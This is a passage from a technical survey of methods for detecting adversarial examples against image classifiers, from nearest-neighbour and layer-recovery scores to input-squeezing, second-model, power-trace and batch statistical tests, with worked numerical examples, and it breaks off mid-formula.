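*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduced DkNN, a detector that checks whether the training data support the classifier's label at every layer. If a picture of a truck has been perturbed so that the classifier labels it a ship, its activations are close to those of other trucks in the early layers but close to those of ships by the last layer, so its neighbours' labels change between layers. The detector finds the $k$ training pictures with the most similar activations at each layer and counts the neighbours whose label differs from the classifier's. It then compares this count with the counts for a held-out set of clean pictures, as *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) explains. The credibility is the share of clean pictures with a count at least as high.

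With ten neighbours at each of four layers, a clean picture of a truck might have 3 neighbours out of 40 with another label, and an attacked one 22. If only 15 of 750 held-out pictures have 22 or more, the attacked picture's credibility is 2%. Low credibility doesn't prove an attack, though. In Papernot and McDaniel's tests, it was also below 10% for pictures they had rotated or otherwise transformed and for objects the network had never learned, so the detector may flag many harmless but unusual inputs.

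DkNN as Papernot and McDaniel proposed it needs only clean images, but published comparisons disagree about whether it needs adversarial examples. Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, list it as a method that doesn't, while Yun and colleagues list it as one that does. However, Abusnaina and colleagues trained all the older detectors in their experiments on a set that included adversarial examples, so DkNN results from such a test are for a different detector from the original.

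Abusnaina and colleagues' own method also considers how the neighbours relate to one another. It keeps a reference set of clean pictures together with an attacked copy of each, and uses only features from the last hidden layer:

1. Find the input's five nearest neighbours in the reference set, and then the five nearest neighbours of each of those.
2. Link the input to all the pictures kept from this search, and link each pair $i, j$ of them with strength

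$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-t\,d(i,j)+\theta)},$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between their features and training sets $t$ and $\theta$.

3. Pass the features and links to a graph network, a neural network that combines information along links, which decides whether the input in the middle is adversarial.

An attacked picture tends to have other attacked pictures among its neighbours, and a detector that compares it only with clean pictures can't use this pattern. Including attacked copies of the reference pictures doubles the storage, to about 330 megabytes for ImageNet with 40,000 clean reference pictures. The method needs only a list of five neighbours for each picture, which takes less than 2 megabytes, rather than a table of links between all pairs.

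### Looking for sudden growth between layers

Yun and colleagues' detector, which they published in 2025 and revised in 2026, needs neither stored pictures nor adversarial examples. It rests on an assumption that they call "A Few Large Shifts": a small perturbation grows suddenly at a few points in the network instead of growing steadily. To test this, they compared each clean picture $x$ with a changed version $x'$ and measured the difference in every layer's activations $z_k$, which have $D_k$ values:

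$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x')-z_k(x)\|_2^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \varepsilon_A}.$$

The growth $A_k$ is how many times larger the difference becomes from one layer to the next, and $\varepsilon_A$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The bound for each pair of layers is the average growth under random crops, mirroring and random noise, plus three standard deviations.

The comparison covered 12 combinations of dataset and network. Growth exceeded the bound somewhere in the network for 87.5% of attacked pictures and 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. Among attacked pictures, this share ranged from 82% to 98% across the combinations. On average, the largest growth made up 70% of the total.

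Part of the gap between 87.5% and 3.6% follows from the definition of an attack. Apart from the tiny constant, the product of all the values of $A_k$ is the change in the label scores divided by the change in the pixels. An attack changes the scores a lot and the pixels very little, so some growth values must be large. Mirroring changes the pixels a lot and the scores very little. The 3.6% is also low partly because the bound comes from the same three kinds of harmless change. The 70% is more direct evidence that the growth is sudden, but Yun and colleagues report it only for attacks, so it is unclear whether harmless changes grow just as suddenly.

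A working detector doesn't have the clean original to compare with. Yun and colleagues therefore use two scores that require only the input itself.

#### Recovery testing

Recovery testing (RT) checks whether the earlier layers fit the last one. For each earlier layer $k$, a small network $R_k$ learns from clean pictures to rebuild that layer's activations from those of the last layer before the label scores, $z_L$. For a new input, the detector measures the error

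$$e_k(x) = \|z_k(x) - R_k(z_L(x))\|_2^2.$$

If an attack makes the last layer's activations for a truck resemble a ship's, the recovery network rebuilds the early activations of a ship, which don't match the actual ones if those still resemble a truck's. Yun and colleagues proved that the error between the actual and rebuilt activations must rise if the attack changes one set more than the other and the difference exceeds twice the largest error for clean pictures. The error may stay low if both change by about the same amount.

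The RT score combines the size of the errors with how unevenly they are spread over the $n$ rebuilt layers:

$$\mathrm{RT}(x) = \big(\ln n - H(p)\big)\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k(x)\Big), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(e).$$

The softmax function turns the errors into shares that add up to 1 and exaggerates the largest. The entropy $H(p)$ is high when the shares are equal. If four layers all have an error of 1, the first factor and the score are both zero. If one of those errors is 5 instead, that layer's share is almost 1, the first factor is 1.12, and the score is 0.78. In Yun and colleagues' tests, the size of the errors contributed far more to detection than their unevenness did.

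#### Logit-layer testing

RT can't check the label scores themselves, also called logits, because no later layer exists from which to rebuild them. Logit-layer testing (LT) covers this gap by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the output moves. It uses $G$ learned image transformations, usually four. Each starts as one that leaves the picture unchanged. Training on clean pictures then adjusts it to alter the intermediate activations as much as possible while keeping the label stable. The score is

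$$\mathrm{LT}(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \Big[\ln\big(H(x)\,\Delta\ell_g + \varepsilon\big) - \ln\big(\Delta z_g + \varepsilon\big)\Big],$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities for the original input, $\Delta z_g$ is the average change in the intermediate activations, and $\varepsilon$ is again a tiny constant. The term $\Delta\ell_g$ is the squared distance between the original label, written as a probability of 1, and the probabilities after the transformation.

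Suppose the classifier still labels a clean truck "truck" after the transformation, with 95% probability, and gives "automobile" the other 5%. Then $\Delta\ell_g$ is $0.05^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.005$. If the classifier labels an attacked truck "ship", and the transformation changes its output to 40% "ship" and 60% "truck", $\Delta\ell_g$ is $0.6^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.72$, or 144 times as large. Whenever the transformation changes the label, $\Delta\ell_g$ is at least 0.5.

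#### Combining the two scores

RT and LT have different scales, so the combined score, RLT, first ranks each against clean pictures. If an input's RT score is higher than 99% of clean RT scores, it gets the value that exceeds 99% of a standard normal distribution, which is 2.33. Yun and colleagues then add the squares:

$$\mathrm{RLT}(x) = \mathrm{RT}_{\text{norm}}(x)^2 + \mathrm{LT}_{\text{norm}}(x)^2.$$

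An input at the 99th percentile for RT and the 90th for LT scores $2.33^2 + 1.28^2 \approx 7.1$, while clean images average 2. If the two scores were independent, a threshold of about 6 would give a 5% false alarm rate, and the detector would flag this input. Because they may not be independent, Yun and colleagues calibrate the threshold directly.

Squaring makes the detector flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. This makes it harder to evade the detector by pushing a score as low as possible, but an attacker who aims for typical values can still weaken it considerably.

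Comparing clean and attacked images suggests that the two scores complement each other. Among images attacked with Carlini-Wagner, 9.6% stayed within the growth bound at every layer but had an unusually high LT score, and another 14.0% exceeded neither limit. For AutoAttack, the shares were 11.4% and 8.9%, respectively.

Fitting RLT requires only clean pictures, but finding the best pair of layers at which to start RT and LT requires testing on attacked pictures. Starting both at the same layer lowered the average AUROC by about 1 percentage point compared with the best pair. The detector also has to be rebuilt for each classifier. For one transformer, Yun and colleagues had to split the activations into pieces and train 80 recovery networks, with about a third as many weights as the classifier.

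| Detector | What it stores | Adversarial examples for training |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with dropout uncertainty | Last-layer features of all training pictures | Yes, to weight the two scores |
| LID | Activations of a clean batch at every layer | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class averages and a covariance matrix per layer | Only to weight the layers |
| DkNN | Activations and labels of the training pictures at every layer, and clean calibration counts | No |
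| Latent neighbourhood graph | Last-layer features of clean pictures and their attacked copies, and a graph network | Yes |
| RLT | Recovery networks, transformations and two lists of clean scores | No |

### When internal features mislead

A feature that reveals attacks on one dataset may not reveal them on another. Feinman and colleagues compared each attacked image with its original and counted how often uncertainty rose and density fell. They ran BIM in two ways, either stopping as soon as the predicted label changed or continuing well past that point.

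| Attack | Digits (MNIST), uncertainty rose | Digits, density fell | CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose | CIFAR-10, density fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92% | 96% | 75% | 70% |
| BIM, stopped early | 99% | 98% | 83% | 76% |
| BIM, continued | 61% | 91% | 4% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 98% | 93% | 92% |

The 4% comes from pictures that lie so far inside the wrong class's region that switching off half the units in a layer hardly affects the label. The classifier's confidence in the wrong label for these pictures is higher than its confidence in the right label was before the perturbation.

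The best settings and layers vary just as much across datasets and networks. Ma and colleagues found that the best kernel density bandwidth was 3.79 on MNIST but 0.26 on CIFAR-10. In Yun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the largest growth was most often at the last step, but in two of their ImageNet networks it was at the first. A detector that reads a single layer may therefore work well on one system and miss most attacks on another.

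Detectors trained on adversarial examples, which Aldahdooh and colleagues call supervised, can also learn patterns specific to one attack. Ma and colleagues trained an uncertainty detector on single-step attacks, so it learned to treat high uncertainty as a sign of attack. Against the continued version of BIM on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.03, meaning it almost always ranked attacked pictures as less suspicious than clean ones. A score that flags both unusually high and unusually low values, as RLT does, could have detected these attacks using the same feature.

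LID did better in that test, with an AUROC of 0.92. But in Yun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, its AUROC against PGD fell from 0.98 to 0.53 when the training attacks didn't include PGD. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also found LID ineffective against adversarial examples made on a different network, which attackers often use when they don't have the classifier's weights.

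In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) train a second neural network to learn which activation patterns indicate an attack, and they expect it to detect future attacks too. But the network learns those patterns from attacks they generate, and LID's result against PGD is a reason to test it on attacks left out of training.

Drenkow (2022) points out in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* that most detectors need large calibration sets of clean pictures. Computing a Mahalanobis distance requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is impossible for 512 features without more than 512 clean pictures. LID estimates from a batch of 100 are unstable, and Ma and colleagues got better detection with 1,000.

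RLT's ranking also becomes coarse. With 100 clean scores, no input can get a value above 2.58 for either component, so an extreme attack gets the same value as the most unusual clean picture. Yun and colleagues measured the effect of sample size on a related score that replaces RT with growth between layers. At a target false alarm rate of 5%, calibrating on 100 clean pictures gave an average detection rate of 83.9% and a false alarm rate of 6.1%. With 10,000 pictures, the figures were 88.7% and 5.0%.

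## Detectors that alter the input or use a second model

A defender who can't read a classifier's activations can still alter the input slightly and see how the output changes, or use a second model to look for evidence of an attack. Most of these detectors need only the image and the classifier's output.

Altering the input helps detect adversarial perturbations because predictions on clean images tend to be more stable than predictions on perturbed ones. A slight blur rarely changes the label of a clean truck image, since the network learned from many slightly different trucks. A perturbation that makes the network label a truck "ship" depends on exact pixel values, so the same blur often weakens it enough to change the label back to "truck".

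### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, run the classifier on the original picture and on several filtered copies. The filters are of the kind that early purifiers used, but here they serve only as a test, and the system still returns the label of the original. If $g(x)$ is the classifier's list of probabilities and $s_i(x)$ is the picture after filter $i$, the score is

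$$\max_i \; \|g(x) - g(s_i(x))\|_1.$$

The score is 0 if no filter changes the probabilities, and 2 if a filter moves the classifier from complete certainty in one label to complete certainty in another.

For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues chose three filters. One reduces each colour to 5 bits, or 32 levels. The second replaces each value with the median of a window of 2 by 2 pixels. The third, called non-local means, averages each small patch with similar patches from the surrounding area. An attacked truck might give these probabilities:

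| Version | Ship | Truck | Automobile | $L_1$ distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| 5-bit colour | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Median filter | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.60 |
| Non-local means | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The score of 1.60 is above the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used, so the detector flags the picture. For a clean truck, the median filter might lower the probability of "truck" from 0.95 to 0.80 and raise the other two probabilities from 0.04 to 0.18 and from 0.01 to 0.02. The distance is then 0.30, and the detector accepts the picture if the other filters give distances no larger than this.

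Taking the maximum lets each filter catch the perturbations it is suited to. Reducing the number of colours removes faint changes spread over the whole picture, while the median filter removes isolated pixels that an attacker has changed a lot. But on a clean picture, the maximum comes from whichever filter does the most damage.

On handwritten digits, reducing pictures to pure black and white hardly affected the classifier, so a threshold of 0.0005 kept false alarms to 5% on the pictures used to set it. On CIFAR-10, reducing each colour to 1 bit changed so many clean predictions that the threshold had to be 1.9997, and the detector caught only 1.3% of attacks. False alarms are most likely for pictures whose label depends on fine texture or that the classifier was already unsure about.

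With all three filters on CIFAR-10, the detector caught an average of 84.5% of successful attacks across eleven attack methods, at a false alarm rate of 4.9%. It caught only 21% of FGSM attacks and 55% of BIM attacks, although their perturbations were only about 4/255 and 2/255. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two attacks make larger changes than the filters can remove. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detector caught at least 98% of attacks from the $L_\infty$ version of Carlini-Wagner, which made larger changes than BIM in both the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ norms.

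Feature squeezing needs no training, only clean pictures to set the threshold. It also works with a classifier rented from a provider, as long as the provider returns probabilities. With three filters, the classifier runs four times per picture instead of once, and the filtering takes additional time. A provider that charges per query would charge four times as much.

### Adding random noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, use random noise instead of filters, and they measure the direction in which the output moves as well as the distance. As *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains, their detector makes many noisy copies of the input and runs a statistical test on the raw label scores. Let $y$ be the label that the classifier returns and $z$ any other label. The log-odds $f_{y,z}(x)$ are the score of $z$ minus the score of $y$, so they are negative for every $z$.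 The test computes

$$\bar g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\frac{f_{y,z}(x+\eta) - f_{y,z}(x) - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the noise, and $\mu_{y,z}$ and $\sigma_{y,z}$ are the average and standard deviation of the same change for clean pictures of class $y$. The detector flags the input if $\bar g_{y,z}$ exceeds its threshold for any $z$.

Suppose the classifier gives an attacked picture of a truck a score of 9 for "ship" and 6 for "truck", so the log-odds of truck against ship are 6 − 9 = −3. Adding noise to the picture raises them to −0.5 on average, a rise of 2.5. If noise raises these log-odds by an average of 0.4 for clean ships, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then the attacked picture's rise is (2.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 4.2 standard deviations above the clean average, which is very unusual for a clean picture. The label with the largest rise is also a good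 guess at the right answer, so *The Odds are Odd* proposes using the test to correct labels too.

*Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) reports that the test caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a false alarm rate of 1%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that the test relies on a peculiarity of standard attacks that other adversarial examples may not have.

The running time grows with the number of noisy copies. The method also needs an average and a standard deviation for every ordered pair of labels. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, but ImageNet has 999,000, so some of its estimates would be based on very few pictures. Clean pictures near the boundary between two labels are the most likely to cause false alarms, since noise easily changes their scores.

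In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) apply a noise test to chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Their classifiers return a single number from 0 (healthy) to 1 (diseased). The detector adds Gaussian noise to the image, usually with a standard deviation of 0.03, and records how much the output changes. It repeats this eight times and flags the image if the median change is more than twice the standard deviation of the changes for clean images. For example, if that standard deviation is 0.05, the threshold is 0.10, and an attacked image whose output moves from 0.2 to 0.7 is flagged.

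Averaged over three datasets, three networks and four attacks, the detector caught 94.8% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 3.0%. Detection was easier because each attack stopped as soon as the label changed, leaving the image just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can push it back. An attacker can keep changing the image after that point without knowing about the detector, as in Feinman and colleagues' continued version of BIM, and a little noise may then no longer change the label.

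The main test also left out failed attacks and images that the classifier got wrong before any attack. A separate test of one network on all 624 chest X-rays found a detection rate of 86.1% and a false alarm rate of 3.0%. For the 429 images whose output was within 0.2 of the correct value, the rates were 98.0% and 1.8%. The other 195 images therefore seem to have had a false alarm rate of about 5%. A hospital can't select images this way, because it doesn't know the correct value, but it can send images to a doctor when the model is unsure.

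Setting the threshold requires only clean images, but finding the best noise level requires adversarial images. A level of 0.01 worked best against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The best level against the other three attacks ranged from 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the network and type of image.

### Comparing altered copies in a second model

The noise and filter tests run the altered copies through the same network the attacker has fooled. BEYOND, which He, Yang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, uses a self-supervised model instead. This model learns without labels by producing similar features for altered versions of the same picture. A small added layer, trained on labelled pictures, then turns these features into labels.

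1. Make 50 altered copies of the input, for example by rotating it or changing its colours.
2. Label each copy with the second model, and count how many labels match the original classifier's label for the input.
3. Compare the second model's features for the input with its features for each copy, and count how many copies are similar enough. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction.
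4. Flag the input if either count is below its threshold.

Suppose the classifier labels an attacked truck "ship", but the second model labels 41 of the 50 copies "truck". At most nine copies can then match the classifier's label, so the detector flags the picture. The feature check can catch an attack that also makes the second model mislabel the copies, if the perturbation shifts the input's features more than those of its copies. He and colleagues found that the label check worked better against small perturbations and the feature check against larger ones.

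Both thresholds are set using only clean pictures, with a target false alarm rate of 5%. False alarms arise when the two models disagree about a clean picture. On ImageNet, the classifier labels 80.86% of clean pictures correctly and the second model 68.30%, so for at least 12.56% of them only the classifier is right. Most of the copies of those pictures probably get the wrong label too. Flagging all of those pictures would exceed the 5% target, so the threshold for matching labels must be low, which weakens the check. On CIFAR-10, the two models are almost equally accurate, at 91.53% and 90.74%.

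The running time depends mainly on the number of copies. He and colleagues chose 50 because more copies hardly improved detection. They list BEYOND's computation as 0.715 billion operations, against 38.8 billion for an adversarially trained network. The 0.715 billion must cover only one picture, because the second model uses each of its 19.67 million weights at least once per picture, so the original and its 50 copies need at least a billion operations. All 51 pictures together need about 36 billion, almost as much as the adversarially trained network.

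### Averaging a diffusion model's score

EPS-AD uses a diffusion model as its second model. It adds noise of many different strengths to the input and averages the model's score $s_\theta$, the same function that DiffPure uses:

$$\mathrm{EPS}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[s_\theta(x_t, t)\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the input with noise of strength $t$. It then compares the average with the averages for clean pictures and flags the input if they differ too much. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one noise level, as in SSNI, which uses the length of a similar average.

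The detector needs no access to the classifier, but it does need a diffusion model trained on pictures like those it will check. Clean pictures unlike the training pictures are therefore likely to cause false alarms. The running time increases with the number of noise levels, since each requires a run of a large network. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) timed EPS-AD at 397 seconds for 100 ImageNet pictures, or about 4 seconds each.

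EPS-AD can fail badly when the attacker also uses a diffusion model. Against Diff-PGD, its AUROC was only 0.15, far worse than guessing, probably because that attack uses a diffusion model to make its images look natural.

### Reading a vision-language model's responses

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, protect CLIP and similar models, which classify a picture by comparing it with prompts like "a photo of a ship". Their detector uses the same model, rather than a separate image model, to compare the picture with a fixed set of more general prompts. An attack on the class prompts doesn't directly control these responses, and the detector passes a summary of them to a small second network.

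The response to each prompt is the cosine similarity between the model's features for the picture and for the text. The detector sorts the prompts into seven categories and summarises the responses in 43 numbers. Of these, 28 give the total, average, spread and maximum of the responses in each category. Some of the rest use Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the two strongest categories are from their usual values for clean pictures. Others measure how much the responses change when the detector shifts the picture, blurs it or adjusts its contrast slightly.

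Several of the numbers come from a graph that links prompts with similar meanings. One of them is

$$E(x) = \sum_{\text{linked pairs } i,j} A_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the response to prompt $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. If prompts about boats and harbours have a link of strength 1 and get responses of 0.30 and 0.28, the pair adds only 0.0004. If an attack raises one response and leaves the other at 0.10, the pair adds 0.04, a hundred times as much.

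A test on CIFAR-10 with PGD shows what each group of numbers contributes at a 5% false alarm rate:

| Numbers the detector uses | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Categories only | 74.1% |
| Categories and distance from clean responses | 76.5% |
| Categories and prompt graph | 84.0% |
| Categories and stability under small changes | 88.3% |
| All 43 | 92.9% |

The most useful addition is the stability test, which uses the same idea as feature squeezing. It is also the slowest part, because the model must process four versions of each picture. On an A100, the full detector took 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 13 milliseconds without the altered copies.

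The small network learns from both clean and attacked pictures, so the defender has to generate attacks first. It also compares each input with averages from clean training pictures, so clean pictures from another source, such as satellite images, may cause many false alarms until the defender recalculates those averages.

### Perturbation Forgery

Perturbation Forgery, by Wang and colleagues, trains a second network to recognise adversarial perturbations without any information from the classifier. A detector trained on real attacks can miss attacks that were absent from its training, as LID did with PGD. Wang and colleagues therefore forge perturbations by taking those of one attack and varying them at random:

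1. Attack 1,000 clean pictures with FGSM. Subtract each original from its attacked version, and write the difference as a list of numbers $\eta_k$.
2. Estimate the average and the covariance matrix of these lists:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \eta_k, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k (\eta_k - \hat\mu)(\eta_k - \hat\mu)^{\top}.$$

3. For each training batch $i$, shift both estimates by a random amount:

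$$\hat\mu_i = \hat\mu + \alpha_i m_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma_i = \hat\Sigma + \beta_i V_i.$$

Here $m_i$ and $V_i$ contain random numbers, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ set the size of the shift.

4. For half the pictures in the batch, draw a perturbation from the Gaussian distribution with this average and covariance.
5. Multiply each perturbation by a mask that keeps it only in small areas, add it to the picture, and mark the result as adversarial.
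6. Train the network to tell the altered half of the batch from the clean half.

Adding a random matrix to $\hat\Sigma$ doesn't usually give a valid covariance matrix, so an implementation has to correct the result. Step 4 also filters the draws by their probability. The paper describes this as discarding unlikely draws, but its formula keeps only the unlikely ones.

The mask combines three maps of the picture. A saliency map marks the objects that stand out, and Grad-CAM marks the areas that most influence a classifier's label. The mask keeps only the points within either set of marked areas where a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector, finds a sharp change in brightness. For a truck against the sky, the forged perturbation might cover the edges of the wheels and windows but not the sky.

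#### The assumption that attack noises lie close together

Wang and colleagues assume that the perturbations of different attacks have similar distributions. If so, enough random variation around one attack should cover the others, including attacks that nobody has published yet. They model each attack's perturbations as Gaussian, cut off at the perturbation budget, with an average $\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel value. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. Without the cut-off, the distance between two such distributions over $n$ pixel values satisfies

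$$W^2 = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + n\,(\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2.$$

Their theorem states that two attacks are close if their averages and standard deviations are close. This follows almost directly from the formula, but it doesn't establish that real attacks meet the condition. Their definition of closeness is also very weak, because it requires only that the distance be below some positive number of any size.

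The Gaussian model doesn't fit FGSM well either. FGSM takes a single full-budget step, so almost all of its changes take one of two values instead of following a bell curve. A forged perturbation also doesn't depend on the picture or the classifier, so it probably won't change the label. The network therefore seems to learn to recognize perturbations by their appearance, whether or not they fool the classifier.

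The better support for the assumption is experimental. Wang and colleagues repeated the training on CIFAR-10 with other attacks in step 1, and the AUROC stayed above 0.99 for each one. They needed at least 500 perturbations to estimate the distribution well.

#### What the mask contributes

Gradient-based attacks such as PGD spread their changes over the whole picture. Attacks that use generative models often concentrate them on objects and fine detail, and the mask imitates this. Wang and colleagues removed one part of the mask at a time and measured the AUROC against five generative attacks on 100 ImageNet classes:

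| Attack | Full mask | No saliency map | No Grad-CAM | No Sobel filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| TTP | 0.968 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.724 |
| M3D | 0.936 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| Diff-Attack | 0.922 | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.523 |
| Diff-PGD | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.555 |

Without the Sobel filter, the detector does little better than guessing against the last two attacks. CDA is the exception, apparently because it spreads its changes more evenly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the forged noise must be sparse, or the network won't learn to detect local changes.

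Removing either of the other two maps has little effect. They mark overlapping areas, so each can partly replace the other, but the experiment never removes both. A Sobel filter alone might therefore work about as well and would be simpler.

At test time, the detector needs only one run of the trained network, without the mask or the classifier. Wang and colleagues measured 4.85 seconds for 100 ImageNet pictures, or about 49 milliseconds each, which is roughly 80 times as fast as EPS-AD. False alarms are most likely on clean pictures with faint noise around their edges, for instance from a cheap camera sensor or JPEG compression. Adding harmless noisy pictures to the training data, as for LID, would probably reduce them.

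### Reading a chip's power use

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) is meant for small networks on microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside many devices, and needs neither the classifier's weights nor its label scores. A manufacturer may buy such a network as a locked program, but can still measure how much power the chip draws while running it. The power draw depends slightly on the numbers the chip is processing, so unusual activations can show up in the measurements.

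The preparation uses roughly 100 to 150 clean inputs per class:

1. Put a small resistor in the chip's power supply and record the voltage across it while the network computes its last layer.
2. Filter the recording to keep only a narrow band of frequencies around 26.25 MHz, where the chip's computing activity shows up.
3. Choose one clean recording per class at random as a template, and compute the correlation of every other clean recording in that class with it. Store the average $\bar S$ and the standard deviation $s$ of these correlations.

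For a new input, AdvScan makes one recording, filters it, and computes its correlation $S$ with the template for the label that the network returned. It then calculates

$$t = \frac{S - \bar S}{s}$$

and flags the input if a value this extreme has a probability below 1 in 100,000. If an attacked "0" makes the network return "6", for example, AdvScan compares its recording with those of genuine sixes. With 100 clean correlations, the limit is about 4.7 standard deviations.

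Paul and Zuzak call this a one-sample t-test, whose usual formula divides $s$ by $\sqrt{n}$. Here $n$ has to be 1, the number of new recordings. Setting $n$ to 100, the number of stored recordings, would make $t$ ten times as large, and the detector would flag most clean inputs.

In 318,400 tests of image and speech networks on two chips, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. Its threshold relies on the correlations for clean inputs being normally distributed. Paul and Zuzak checked this with about 100 recordings per class, too few to reveal much about events as rare as 1 in 100,000. Without that assumption, the calibration rule for clean inputs would require 99,999 recordings per class.

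Running AdvScan on the same chip as the network takes 2.6 milliseconds in total, compared with 0.96 milliseconds for the network alone. With an external chip, the delay ranges from 13 to 871 milliseconds, depending mostly on the connection. However, an external recorder can sample the signal faster. The one Paul and Zuzak used takes 105 million samples a second, while the chips' own converters take about 5 million. That is too few to record a 26.25 MHz signal directly, so the signal appears at a false lower frequency and the filter has to change to match.

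AdvScan requires physical access to the device, so a company that rents a classifier over the internet cannot use it. In the tests, a trigger signal marked when the last layer was running. If the program is locked, the defender has to find that moment from the pattern of the recording.

AdvScan can also raise false alarms when a chip ages, a fault occurs or the network is updated, because it can't distinguish the resulting changes in power use from those caused by an attack. Paul and Zuzak recommend repeating the preparation from time to time, which means collecting new clean recordings for every class on each device.

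## Detecting attacks across a batch or stream of inputs

The signs of an attack may be too faint to flag one picture, but the same signs in fifty pictures can be strong evidence. Batch detectors therefore test whether a whole batch comes from the clean distribution, rather than whether each input is adversarial.

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The defender keeps a reference set $X$ of $n$ clean inputs and collects the next $m$ inputs as a batch $Y$. The detector computes a statistic $T(X,Y)$ that tends to grow as the two sets become less alike, and flags the batch if it exceeds a threshold $t_\alpha$ for which

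$$\Pr\big(T(X,Y) > t_\alpha \mid Y \text{ is clean}\big) \leq \alpha.$$

When a detector tests batches, its false alarm rate is the share of clean batches that it flags. Its test power is the chance that it flags a batch containing adversarial examples.

### Finding the threshold by shuffling

A permutation test sets the threshold without any attacked inputs. If the batch is clean, the labels "reference" and "batch" are interchangeable. The detector can therefore pool the two sets, repeatedly split them at random, and measure how large the statistic gets by chance.

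Suppose four reference pictures have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a batch of three new pictures has scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two averages, 0.73 − 0.25 = 0.48. There are 35 ways to choose three of the seven pictures as the batch, and none of the other 34 gives a difference this large. If the batch were clean, the real split would give the largest difference only one time in 35, or 2.9%. This is below 5%, so a detector with a 5% false alarm rate flags the batch.

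Now suppose only one of the three new pictures is adversarial, and their scores are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.9. The difference is 0.18, and 20 of the 35 splits give a difference at least as large, so the detector accepts the batch.

Two sets of 50 pictures have about $10^{29}$ possible splits, so in practice the detector tries $R$ random ones and flags the batch if

$$\frac{1 + \#\{r : T_r \geq T(X,Y)\}}{R+1} \leq \alpha,$$

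where $T_r$ is the statistic after shuffle $r$. With 100 shuffles and a 5% target, at most four of the shuffled values may reach the real one. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 shuffles.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, testing inputs in batches flags about as many clean inputs as testing them one at a time. A service that checks a million clean pictures a day in batches of 50 gets about 1,000 false alarms, which cover 50,000 pictures.

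### Maximum mean discrepancy and SAMMD

The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel $k$, a function that returns a high number for two similar inputs and a low one for two different inputs. Its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are clean inputs and $y$ and $y'$ come from the batch. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each set and 0.60 between them, the result is 0. If it is 0.60 within the reference set, 0.55 within the batch and only 0.45 between the two, the result is 0.25. For a suitable kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but an estimate from a small batch is noisy.

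The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test was one of the detection methods that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, and the test failed again. They attributed the failure to a kernel that treats all parts of an image alike, an untuned bandwidth, and the assumption that attacked images are independent.

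Their own test, SAMMD, compares pictures mainly by the classifier's features. The kernel is

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\beta)\,s(x,y) + \beta\big]\,q(x,y),$$

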